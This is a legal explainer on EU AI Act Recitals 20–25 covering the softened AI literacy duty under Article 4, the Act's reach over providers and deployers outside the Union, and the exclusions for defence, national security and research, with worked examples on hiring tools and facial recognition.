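# EU AI Act Recitals 20–25: AI literacy, reach beyond the Union, and the exclusions for defence, national security and research

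## What the recitals do, and the duty to support AI literacy

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. It has separate rules for transparency and for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

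Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether for payment or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a company that sells CV-screening software is a provider, and an employer that buys and uses it is a deployer.

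"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, or for the provider's own use in the Union, for its intended purpose. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system solely for its own loan officers puts it into service without placing it on the market, so the bank is both provider and deployer.

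The Act opens with 180 recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the articles after them. Recitals 20 to 25 correspond to these rules:

| Recital | Subject | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | AI literacy | Article 4, with the definition in Article 3(56) |
| 21 | Providers inside and outside the Union; deployers in the Union | Article 2(1)(a) and (b) |
| 22 | Companies outside the Union whose AI output people use inside it; foreign police and judicial cooperation | Article 2(1)(c) and Article 2(4) |
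| 23 | Union institutions as providers or deployers | Article 3(3) and (4), whose definitions include public bodies |
| 24 | Military, defence and national security uses | Article 2(3) |
| 25 | Scientific research and pre-market development | Article 2(6) and (8) |

It is settled law that a recital cannot override an article. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a preamble has "no binding legal force", and that nobody can rely on it to depart from an article or to read one in a way clearly contrary to its wording. A German company had received an export subsidy for cheese it sold to Yugoslavia in 1990, and customs officials later wanted the money back because the cheese was for processing. A German court asked whether a recital settled the matter, since it described the subsidy as one for products that people eat directly. The Court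 of Justice held that the cheese could qualify for the subsidy if it fitted one of the product codes in the regulation's annex.

A recital can therefore help decide between two readings of an article when the wording allows both, but it cannot change the meaning of clear wording. The Commission, the Union's executive, has also issued guidelines on prohibited AI practices, dated 4 February 2025, which include an interpretation of the exclusions in Article 2. Like the recitals, these 2025 Guidelines are not binding.

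The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. Its first five articles, including Article 4, have applied since 2 February 2025, and the general date of application was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It rewrote Article 4 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

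### What AI literacy covers

Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow providers, deployers and "affected persons" to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm. Affected persons include job applicants whom an employer assesses with a screening tool.

The definition fits Article 4 badly because it concerns the literacy of providers and deployers, whereas Article 4 concerns their staff, who are normally neither. Cabral (2025) concluded that if the definition cannot apply in this context, then Article 4, which depends on it, cannot apply either. That is hard to accept, because a company has skills only through the people who work for it, and the definition makes sense when read that way. The legislators evidently thought it workable, since they left it unchanged when they rewrote Article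 4.

Recital 20 gives examples of what AI literacy can include. Developers can learn how to apply technical elements correctly while they build a system, and users can learn what precautions to take and how to interpret the output suitably. People affected by a decision made with AI's help should know enough to understand what it will mean for them. The recital also connects literacy with "democratic control", better working conditions and compliance, since everyone in the AI supply chain should understand enough for the Act to work.

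Only part of this reached the binding text. Article 4, in both its versions, requires providers and deployers to take AI literacy measures for their own staff and for others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. It requires them to consider the people affected, such as applicants, patients and borrowers, only when deciding what staff need to know, and Recital 20 gives those people no right to training.

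### From "ensure" to "support"

The 2024 version required measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers must instead take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and a new sentence clarifies that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The measures must still take into account people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it.

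The old duty already required only effort. "To their best extent" never meant that every employee had to pass a test. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on the old wording, confirmed that companies had no obligation to measure what their employees knew. It was first published on 7 May 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The new wording no longer requires companies to do their best to reach a sufficient level of AI literacy, so an authority can now ask only whether their measures help people learn and fit the staff, the context and the people affected.

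Some of the work has moved to public bodies. The Commission and the Member States must support providers and deployers, especially small and medium-sized firms, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, where representatives of the Member States sit, must adopt recommendations, including common objectives. Article 4 sets no date for either task and does not guarantee that a company that copies the examples will be compliant. The Commission already runs a repository of companies' literacy practices, and its page *AI talent, skills and literacy* warns that replicating them brings no automatic presumption of compliance.

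The Omnibus amended articles and annexes of the Act but none of its recitals. Recital 20 therefore keeps its 2024 wording, under which literacy should equip people with the "necessary notions" for informed decisions. Under the *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* ruling, the word "necessary" cannot preserve the old "sufficient" standard, because the article now expressly disclaims any specific level. The Omnibus's own recital 8 is a better guide to how strict the duty is, since it gives the reasons for the new wording. Recital 20 is still useful because neither Article 4 nor the definition lists what literate staff should know. An authority or a court can draw on the recital's examples, above all the interpretation of a system's output.

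### How the compromise came about

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 after a public consultation, a "reality check" with stakeholders and a panel of small firms, which it describes in a memorandum on the register of the Council of the EU. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reported at the time that the proposal would replace the mandatory AI literacy duty. According to Annexa, a compliance vendor, the replacement would have been an encouragement. The Council, which represents the national governments, also favoured a voluntary model.

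Parliament instead voted on 26 March 2026, according to Annexa, to keep the obligation but lower the standard to "supporting the improvement of AI literacy". Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The final wording is close to what Parliament wanted and keeps the duty binding, which was the main question. The sentence about individual levels was probably a concession Parliament made in return.

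In recital 8 the legislators explained why they softened the duty. They said stakeholders' experience had shown that strict obligations do not suit every type of provider and deployer, and that data indicated an additional compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The recital contains no figures to show how heavy that burden was. Under the Commission's own guidance it need not have been heavy, because a company needed no certificate, AI officer or particular format of training and could simply keep an internal record of what it had done.

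The better complaint is that a small firm without a lawyer could not know what "sufficient" meant, and the Commission declined to define it. Vague standards cost firms money even when the standards are low, because cautious firms buy more training than they need. *EU AI Act* (KI-Campus, 2026) welcomed the outcome as a pragmatic recalibration that at least kept the duty.

Critics reply that the new text is no clearer. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, argue that the amendment reduces companies' legal exposure without resolving the vagueness. Meanwhile, according to figures they cite, 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, and nearly a quarter of European workers now use it for work tasks.

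They also found no published evidence that any literacy programme, corporate or public, achieves what Article 4 calls for. Employers mostly train for productivity, and a person who writes excellent prompts may still fail to notice when a model's output is misleading. Course sellers don't have to meet any minimum quality standard. The validated tests of AI literacy are of little help because researchers built them for students and the general population.

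This evidence gives some support to both the critics and the legislators. If nobody can yet show that training produces literacy, companies could not have shown that they had met a duty to reach a "sufficient level", and the legislators had reason to drop it. But a company may now be able to satisfy the law with a course that teaches its staff very little. That depends largely on whether the Commission's examples and the Board's objectives turn out to be specific enough to rule such courses out.

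### Fines and supervision

For most companies, whether a breach of Article 4 can lead to a fine depends on national law. Article 99(3) to (5) of the Act sets fines for particular infringements, and Cabral pointed out that a breach of the literacy duty is not among them. Cabral concluded that the Act on its own gives no basis for a fine.

But Article 99(1) requires Member States to set penalties for *any* infringement, and these may include administrative fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. The European Commission expects national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to be able to penalise breaches of Article 4 under national law. Any penalty must be proportionate, and the Commission thinks one is more likely where there is proof that an incident resulted from poor training or guidance. Companies may therefore face different penalties in different countries. The Netherlands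 consulted until 1 June 2026 on a bill that designates supervisors and sets out penalties, according to the vendor SAIG.

The Omnibus created a stricter regime for some providers. The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive competence over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI systems that belong to very large online platforms and search engines. A chatbot from the company that trained its model is an example of the first group. Under the new Article 75c, the Office can fine these providers for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, including Article 4, which Article 99(4) does not list. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* gives the ceiling in Article 99(4) as €15 million or 3% of turnover.

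The law that softened the literacy duty also introduced the first Union-level fine that companies can face for breaching it. The Commission's questions and answers, which leave enforcement of Article 4 entirely to national authorities, are out of date on this point.

A person harmed because a company neglected the duty may also be able to sue under national law, though the Act creates no right to compensation.

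National authorities began to supervise the duty only in August 2026, so enforcement has had little time to develop. It is unclear whether any of them has yet acted on a breach. In May, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identified the first two cases at the Court of Justice that invoke the Act. Both concern Article 86, on the right to an explanation of certain decisions.

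### A 40-person firm that screens applicants

Suppose a firm with 40 employees buys a tool that scores job applications. Two people in personnel use it, the managing director reads its shortlists, and an outside recruiter runs it in busy months. The supplier is the provider and the firm is a deployer. The firm's duty covers all four people, including the outside recruiter. It covers the other 37 employees only if they use another AI system. By the Commission's reading, even staff who only use ChatGPT to write advertising copy should at least learn that it can generate false information.

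Until 26 July 2026 the firm had to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Commission expected a company at least to give its people a general understanding of AI, consider its own role and the risks of the systems it uses, and base its training on that analysis. Here that might have meant a session on what the score measures and omits, how it can disadvantage some groups, when to set it aside, and how a wrong score affects an applicant. Handing out the supplier's manual would probably not have been enough. A note of who attended and what the session covered would have served as the record. If one of the users still treated a low score as an automatic rejection after the training, an authority could have asked whether the firm had done its best.

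The same session and note satisfy the new Article 4, and the firm is no longer responsible for that one user's level of understanding. It could probably do less and still comply, for example by giving a short briefing on this tool and naming a person to ask. Doing nothing would still be a breach. A generic course on writing better prompts arguably would be too, because the measures must still reflect the context of use and the applicants affected.

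Velasco and colleagues would have the firm go further. They propose baseline training for everyone, training on the specific system for people whose jobs require AI, and a documented competence assessment, reviewed at least once a year, for people who operate or oversee a high-risk system. Article 4 requires no such assessment. The firm's four users would belong in the top tier, since hiring tools generally count as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some tools that do narrow or preparatory work, but never a tool that profiles people, as tools that score applicants on their personal characteristics usually do.

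Deployers of high-risk systems also have a firmer duty under Article 26. They must make sure that the staff who handle these systems have enough training to do so and to exercise human oversight. Velasco and colleagues stress that the Omnibus did not change this duty. Its content is the same, but its start date has moved, and it will apply to hiring tools only from 2 December 2027. A tool already on the market by that date will come under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

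For at least sixteen months, then, the softened Article 4 is the firm's only training duty under the Act. The original Act made the same exception for tools on the market before 2 August 2026, so Article 26 would have applied to this firm's tool only if its design later changed significantly. The postponement matters more to a firm whose hiring tool first comes onto the market between August 2026 and December 2027. Without the Omnibus, that firm would have had the Article 26 duty from its first day of use, as well as the old duty to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy.

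## Companies outside the Union whose AI output is used inside it

The literacy duty, like the rest of the Act, binds only companies within the scope set by Article 2. Article 2(1) covers providers and deployers in three ways. Point (a) covers providers that place an AI system or general-purpose model on the Union market, or put a system into service in the Union, wherever they are based. Point (b) covers deployers established or located in the Union. Point (c), the output rule, covers providers and deployers in a third country, meaning any country outside the Union, "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

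Foreign companies with European customers usually come under point (a), even if they have no European office. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a company places a system on the market when it offers access online through a programming interface, a cloud service or a download, even for free. Under Recital 21, the rules should apply to providers "in a non-discriminatory manner", whether they are established in the Union or elsewhere. A hiring tool made in Toronto must therefore meet the same requirements as one made in Munich if both are sold to a Spanish employer. The only deployers Recital 21 mentions are those in the Union, and Recital 22 gives the reasons for going further.

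### Outsourcing to a third country

Suppose a Dutch bank hires an Indian company to assess loan applicants. The bank collects the applicants' data lawfully and transfers it to India. There the contractor runs the data through a credit-scoring system that would count as high-risk under the Act, and sends the scores back. Nobody has placed the system on the Union market, or put it into service or used it in the Union, so points (a) and (b) cover neither the contractor nor the system's maker.

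Recital 22 describes these steps in general terms and states that the output rule aims to prevent circumvention of the Act and to protect people located in the Union. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives the example of a company in the Union that outsources its recruitment to a firm abroad.

The law can sometimes hold the Dutch bank responsible, depending on who has authority over the AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain authority as responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. The bank may be the deployer if it tells its contractor which system to run and how, but probably isn't if it only buys finished scores. The Commission gives the parallel case of a company that commissions an advertisement and leaves its agency to decide whether to use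 AI. Without the output rule, a borrower whose bank only buys scores might therefore have no provider or deployer with duties towards them under the Act.

The output rule refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models. If the Indian contractor built its scoring system on an American company's model, the rule could apply to the contractor but not to the American company as a model provider. A model provider comes under the Act by placing its model on the Union market. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that, under Recital 97, this includes building the model into the provider's own system and putting that system into service. Pistillo also thinks the output rule could apply to a developer that runs a system only in-house abroad and shares the output with its staff in the Union.

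The large model developers mostly offer their models in the Union anyway, so the argument about them is over how far back into a model's development the duties reach. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, a policy brief whose research Meta and Google supported, asks whether a model trained lawfully under another country's copyright law may still be offered in the Union if that law differs from the Union's.

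### Actual use and intended use

Under Recital 22, the rule should apply to the extent that the output "is intended to be used" in the Union, but Article 2(1)(c) does not mention intention. Hickman and Harper give an example of what can follow in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*. A British design company uses an AI image generator to make a logo for a customer in Morocco. The customer later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. Read literally, the article then applies to the design company, even though it knew nothing about the French office. Even a contract forbidding use in the Union would not prevent this if the customer broke it.

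The designer would have few duties beyond AI literacy, because a logo is not a deepfake and making one is not a high-risk use. But the same reasoning would apply to a company whose system scores borrowers or job applicants, and that company would have heavy duties.

The drafting history gives some support to the literal reading. According to Bartylla's *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, Parliament proposed including intention in the binding text, and the negotiators moved it to the recital. A company therefore cannot safely rely on the word "intended" alone, though it can argue that "used in the Union" is unclear enough for the recital to help interpret it.

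The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 base the Act's reach beyond the Union on what a company can foresee. If an interactive or generative system is not on the Union market, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use of its output in the Union should not by itself bring its third-country provider under the Act, though authorities may still treat the output as non-compliant. A third-country deployer is bound if it foresees that its output will circulate in the Union, but not if the output arrives through channels it could neither foresee nor control. *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, lists this clarification among the material changes from the May 2026 draft.

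The British designer would be safe under this approach. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission wrote them for the transparency duties in Article 50, such as labelling deepfakes. They are good evidence of how the Commission understands the output rule, though an authority dealing with a hiring tool could take a different view.

The GDPR, the Union's data protection law, has a narrower test. Under Article 3(2), it applies to a company without an establishment in the Union if the company offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. To count as offering, the company must target people in the Union, so a website that they can merely open is not enough. The Commission is stricter about deepfakes under the AI Act, because it treats anyone who posts one on the open internet as foreseeing its use in the Union.

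### Who counts as a provider

A second drafting problem is that the output rule may add nothing for providers. A developer becomes a provider only by placing its system on the Union market or putting it into service. If putting into service must also take place in the Union, every provider already comes under point (a).

The definition of putting into service probably explains how a company with no customer in Europe can be a provider under the Act. It covers supply "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use in the Union", and "in the Union" can be read as applying only to "own use". On that reading, a company that supplies its tool to an employer in Chicago has put it into service and is a provider.

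Pistillo notes that it is still unclear how "in the Union" in this definition will be interpreted. The Commission's 2026 guidelines accept the wider result without discussing the grammar, since they refer to third-country providers whose systems are neither on the market nor in service in the Union. A court would have good reason to agree, because the narrow reading leaves the word "providers" in point (c) without effect.

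### Where an output is used

The Act doesn't define where an output is used. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, studied what the Act means for companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They found little official guidance on outputs that someone in the Union sees only incidentally, dashboards shared across a corporate group, or outputs that pass through a human reviewer. In their view, human review doesn't take an output outside the rule, because an output that informs a decision can still count as used.

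Bartylla gives the most developed answer. He first distinguishes outsourcing from what he calls offshoring. In outsourcing, a contractor abroad runs the system and sends the output to a client in the Union, as in the Dutch bank's case. Bartylla considers that output to be used in the Union if supplying the system itself to the client would have placed it on the Union market.

In offshoring, the company that wants the output runs the system itself, but abroad. A foreign dating app might match its European users with a system that sorts them by sensitive traits from their biometric data, which the Act prohibits. No output goes to a client in the Union, so the hypothetical question does not help. Bartylla proposes a three-part test instead:

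- If the system controls a physical environment, the output is used where that environment is. An AI system that cools a server farm in Canada is outside the Act even if hospitals in Belgium depend on the servers.
- If other Union law already regulates the activity and addresses similar risks, the territorial scope of that law decides. Examples are banking law for credit scores, discrimination law for hiring, and the GDPR for much else.
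- In the few remaining cases, such as AI systems in arbitration, the output is used where the affected person is.

He mainly argues that the Union has already balanced protection against cross-border trade in these other laws. Under banking law, for instance, a foreign bank may serve a European customer who approached it unprompted. If the AI Act applied whenever a European was at risk, it would upset that balance. He adds that the output rule is easier to predict because companies can look up the scope of existing laws.

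The opposing view is that a risk to a person in the Union is enough for the Act to apply. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes roughly this position in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, stating that the Act applies if a system's use "has an impact on people in the EU". An earlier set of Commission answers, preserved on the Flemish government agency VLAIO's page *Artificial Intelligence*, also treated the Act as covering systems whose use affects people located in the Union. The Commission's current summary, *Scope and objectives*, mentions only placing systems on the market, putting them into service and using them in the Union. This change of wording proves little, because none of these pages contains a legal argument and the current summary leaves out the output rule.

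Recital 22's protective aim supports the broader reading, but the text refers to where the output is used, not where its effects are felt. Bartylla also points to Article 2(1)(g), which extends the Act to affected persons in the Union. In Parliament's version, that point covered only people affected by systems on the market or in service in the Union, so it did not widen the Act's reach over companies. Bartylla sees no sign that the policy changed when this limit was removed from the final text. This is the least convincing part of his case, because deleting a limit is itself some evidence of a change.

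His test also gives no rule for choosing between discrimination law and the GDPR, which both cover hiring but differ in territorial scope. Still, the test follows the words of the article more closely than a pure risk test does, and it gives companies something to check in advance.

### A job in Lyon

Suppose a company's head office in Chicago uses an AI tool to rank applicants for a job in Lyon. An American firm makes the tool and has no customers in the Union. The company is the deployer, and the toolmaker is a provider if the wider definition is right. The result depends on the reading:

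| Reading | The employer | The toolmaker |
|---|---|---|
| The output is used where people act on the ranking | Outside the Act if Chicago alone decides; inside if managers in Lyon work from the ranking | Same result as for the employer |
| Bartylla's test | Inside, because Union discrimination law very probably covers hiring for Lyon | Inside, unless it did everything reasonable to prevent use in the Union |
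| Risk to a person in the Union is enough | Inside for applicants in the Union | Inside for the same applicants, even if it knew nothing of them |
| Targeting, by analogy with the GDPR | Probably inside, because it is recruiting for the Union | Outside |
| Foreseeability, by analogy with the 2026 guidelines | Inside | Outside if the use was incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised |

Bartylla's test and the risk reading give different results when only the applicant or only the job is in the Union. If someone in Casablanca applies for the Lyon job, Bartylla's test still covers the ranking, but the risk reading does not, because the applicant is outside the Union. If someone in Lyon applies for a job in Chicago, the risk reading probably covers the ranking and Bartylla's test probably does not.

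Intention makes little difference to the employer, which knows where the job is. Bartylla thinks knowledge should be enough, and that the deployer's knowledge should count because a toolmaker generally does not care what happens to the output. Since this binds the toolmaker by its customer's choice, he adds a limit based on the principle of proportionality in the Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A provider should not be liable if it has taken all reasonable steps to keep its output out of the Union, for example by building warnings into the system. A contract term against use in the Union would presumably help too. A toolmaker that sells to multinationals with neither a warning nor such a term would have a weaker defence.

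If the Act applies, the employer must already meet the literacy duty. Once the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools in December 2027, it must also train staff for human oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs and ensure that the input data it controls is representative. Yusifli (2024) adds in *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that "any affected person" may ask the deployer to explain a decision. This would include a rejected applicant in Lyon.

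The toolmaker's duties would be much heavier, even though they would arise from one customer's vacancy in France. It would need risk management, data governance, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, and would have to register the tool in a Union database. The transitional rule may exempt an existing tool until its design changes significantly, but only if supplying it in Chicago counts as putting it into service, the same reading that makes the toolmaker a provider.

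### Enforcing the duty abroad

The Act's usual link to a foreign provider is an authorised representative in the Union, who keeps the technical documents for ten years and cooperates with the authorities. *EU AI Act unpacked #3* (Freshfields, 2024) compares the role with a GDPR representative's. Article 22 requires a provider to appoint one before it makes a high-risk system available on the Union market. But the toolmaker in Chicago never does that, so it may not need a representative, even though it is the company hardest for a French authority to reach. Foreign deployers don't need one either.

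An authority would start with the employer's presence in Lyon. If the employer has a French subsidiary that uses the ranking, the authority can deal with the subsidiary directly. If the employer has only a branch, the authority could argue that the company has an establishment in the Union and comes under point (b). That would avoid the dispute about output. Any applicant can prompt an investigation by complaining to the authority under Article 85.

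An authority could fine the toolmaker but would struggle to collect the money, since American courts do not generally enforce foreign fines. The toolmaker is more likely to face commercial pressure from its customers. An employer that must answer to a French authority will ask its supplier for documents, and may change supplier if it gets none.

### Is the rule too broad?

The case for the rule is strongest in outsourcing. Without it, a company in the Union could send its riskiest decisions abroad and buy back the results, while competitors that kept the work at home paid to comply. The client also chose the arrangement, and the contractor knows where its output is going. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) connects the Act's reach with both fair competition and protecting people's rights, and notes that the most powerful technology companies come from outside the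 Union.

The case against this rule is strongest for toolmakers. Hickman and Harper conclude that any provider or deployer in the world risks coming under the Act because of events beyond its control. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* adds that a developer has to anticipate, while building a system, whether anyone will later use its results in the Union. A company can't sensibly design for that, but either Bartylla's limit or the Commission's foreseeability test would remove most of the unfairness.

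Uncertainty burdens companies even where the Act does not apply. Okoro and Radeljić write that European clients can use contracts to demand testing results, audit rights and incident reports from African suppliers, sometimes beyond what the law requires of those suppliers. A small company may find it cheaper to accept these terms than to dispute them. Okoro and Radeljić ask the Commission's AI Office for guidance specifically for third countries. Guidance that extended the foreseeability test to high-risk systems would answer much of the criticism, and the Commission could issue it well before December 2027.

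### Foreign police and the Union's own institutions

Without an exemption, the output rule would also apply to foreign governments. If the FBI ran a photograph through a face-matching system and sent the result to the French police, it would be a third-country deployer whose output is used in the Union. Article 2(4) therefore exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations when they use AI under agreements or other cooperation with the Union or its Member States on law enforcement and justice. The exemption applies only if the foreign country or international organisation provides adequate safeguards for people's fundamental rights and freedoms.

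Under the European Commission's 2025 Guidelines, the market surveillance authorities that supervise AI in policing and justice assess these safeguards. The exemption can extend to private companies that a foreign state has entrusted with specific tasks in support of the cooperation. Whether it protects a company that merely sold the FBI its software is less clear, since Article 2(4) mentions only the authorities and organisations themselves. Under Recital 22, governments should make "utmost efforts" to align the terms with the Act when they revise these agreements or conclude new ones.

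Recital 23 adds that the Act should apply to the Union's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies when they act as providers or deployers. The Commission's 2025 Guidelines confirm that this includes the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex. If the FBI sends Europol a face match, the FBI may be exempt, but Europol must still make sure that its use of the match complies with Union law.

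## The exclusion for military, defence and national security uses

Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national security uses from the Act, so a national intelligence service can use a face match to stop a coup without complying with the Act. Europol must comply when it uses the same match. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 2(3). The text published by the European Union replaces paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adds a paragraph 13, and the redline in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no edits to paragraph 3.

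### What Article 2(3) excludes

Under the first subparagraph, the Act does not apply to areas outside Union law and does not affect the Member States' competences over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work. This largely restates Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each Member State.

The second subparagraph contains the exclusion that companies and agencies will usually rely on. The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified, and whatever type of entity carries out the activity. Because of the words "in so far", the same system can be outside the Act in one use and inside it in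 another.

The third subparagraph deals with foreign systems that would otherwise come under the output rule. Suppose the Italian defence ministry buys threat reports from an American firm, which runs its software in Virginia and sends only the reports. The firm stays outside the Act as long as the reports are used in the Union exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the ministry passes them to the police for smuggling investigations, the firm can no longer rely on the exclusion.

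The exclusion depends on the purpose for which an AI system is used, regardless of who uses it. The European Commission confirms in its 2025 Guidelines that private operators can benefit from the exclusion when a Member State entrusts them with national security tasks. By the same logic, an army is not automatically exempt. If soldiers use an AI system to decide who receives food after an earthquake, the purpose is humanitarian and the Act applies.

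The second and third subparagraphs mention only AI systems, whereas the research exclusion in Article 2(6) also mentions models. A company that offers a general-purpose model on the Union market therefore keeps its duties for that model even if an army is one of its customers. The outcome is less clear if a company supplies a model only to defence ministries. The company would have to argue that the whole activity is outside Union law under the first subparagraph.

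### The reasons for the exclusion

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies the defence and national security exclusions separately. The defence exclusion is based on Article 4(2) and on the special character of national and common Union defence policy. Because public international law governs that policy, the recital treats that law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. The national security exclusion is based on the Member States' sole responsibility for national security, the operational needs of the work and the national rules that already apply to it.

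The strength of this argument depends on how good the other rules are. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, list the treaties that bind armies whatever technology they use, including the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Geneva Conventions of 1949. But courts enforce them years after the event, if at all, and it is harder to determine who is responsible for an attack when software helped to choose the target.

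Constantino and van der Linden give the Netherlands as a favourable example on national security. Its 2017 intelligence law requires the secret service to ensure that its data is accurate and complete and that its algorithmic models are trustworthy. Those rules may have much the same effect as the Act's requirements on human oversight and accuracy. Other Member States may have weaker rules, and the exclusion applies equally to them.

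### How governments widened the exclusion

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, compares the drafts and shows that the Slovenian Presidency of the Council then added national security. The exclusion in the final text also covers defence, private entities and foreign systems.

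France pushed hardest for the exclusion, according to *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), which draws on minutes of closed meetings of the national ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. The word "maintained" fits the drafting history, since the governments had added national security to the Council's text about a year earlier. A source in Parliament told the journalists that this was one of the toughest battles of the negotiations, and that Parliament lost it.

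The Commission's proposal excluded systems "developed *or* used" for military purposes, so a company could have argued that a system developed for the army remained exempt when the police later used it. The exclusion in the final article is narrower in this respect because it no longer refers to development.

The governments' best argument is sovereignty, because the Treaty reserves national security to them. Their argument from secrecy is weaker. An intelligence service cannot publish a list of its surveillance tools, but the legislators had already found ways to keep police systems confidential. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a critical report on AI in policing and border control, describes how police and migration authorities control their supervisors' access to technical documents. The legislators could have given intelligence services similar or stronger protection and still required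 their systems to be accurate and secure. ECNL argued during the negotiations that the Act's requirements are basic and that an agency making high-stakes decisions has its own reasons to want reliable software.

### One facial recognition system in four situations

Suppose a company builds a system that compares faces on street cameras with a watchlist in real time. The Act prohibits the police from using such a system in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in crimes listed in the Act. To use an exception, the police need a national law that allows it and, except in urgent cases, prior authorisation from a court or independent authority. These rules have applied since February 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027.

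**The company sells it only to an intelligence agency.** The Act does not apply to the sale or to the agency's national security use, so the company has no duties for this system. The agency can watch a public square without the authorisation the police would need, and it can hire a private operator to do the watching. The European Commission gives almost exactly this example in its Guidelines.

**The agency later lends it to the police.** Under Recital 24, even temporary use for law enforcement brings the system under the Act, and the body that uses it for the new purpose should ensure that it complies. The Commission adds that the police must check compliance before they start using it. That may be very difficult once the high-risk rules apply, because the company never had to write the technical documentation that the police would need. The police might also become the system's provider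 under Article 25, which applies to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

If the company sells the system to both from the start, the system is dual-use, and the company must comply with the Act as its provider. The agency can still use it for national security without complying with the Act.

If the company sells the system to the police and the agency then uses it, the agency's national security use is outside the Act, whether or not the system is modified. Recital 24 states broadly that such a system "should not fall within the scope", but the company keeps its duties towards the police because the exclusion in the article applies only in so far as the purpose is an excluded one.

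The exclusion is weak when a national security system is lent to the police. A system's intended purpose depends on what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company could therefore describe its product as solely for national security and leave its customers to deal with any later use. If the company knew from the outset that the police would share the system, an authority could argue that the company had supplied a dual-use system, but the authority would need evidence of what the company knew.

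A developer with both civilian and national security customers can sell one compliant system to all of them. It needs a second version only if an agency wants something that the AI Act forbids or makes too expensive. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, therefore overstates the problem in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), which predicts that such developers will have to build at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that a separate product would be profitable. If that is right, market pressure may lead developers to supply many agencies with compliant systems anyway.

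### Where national security ends

The Act does not define national security. The European Commission takes its definition from *La Quadrature du Net*, an October 2020 ruling of the Court of Justice. National security is the State's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. It includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. The Court has since held that road safety and the organisation of the courts fall outside national security.

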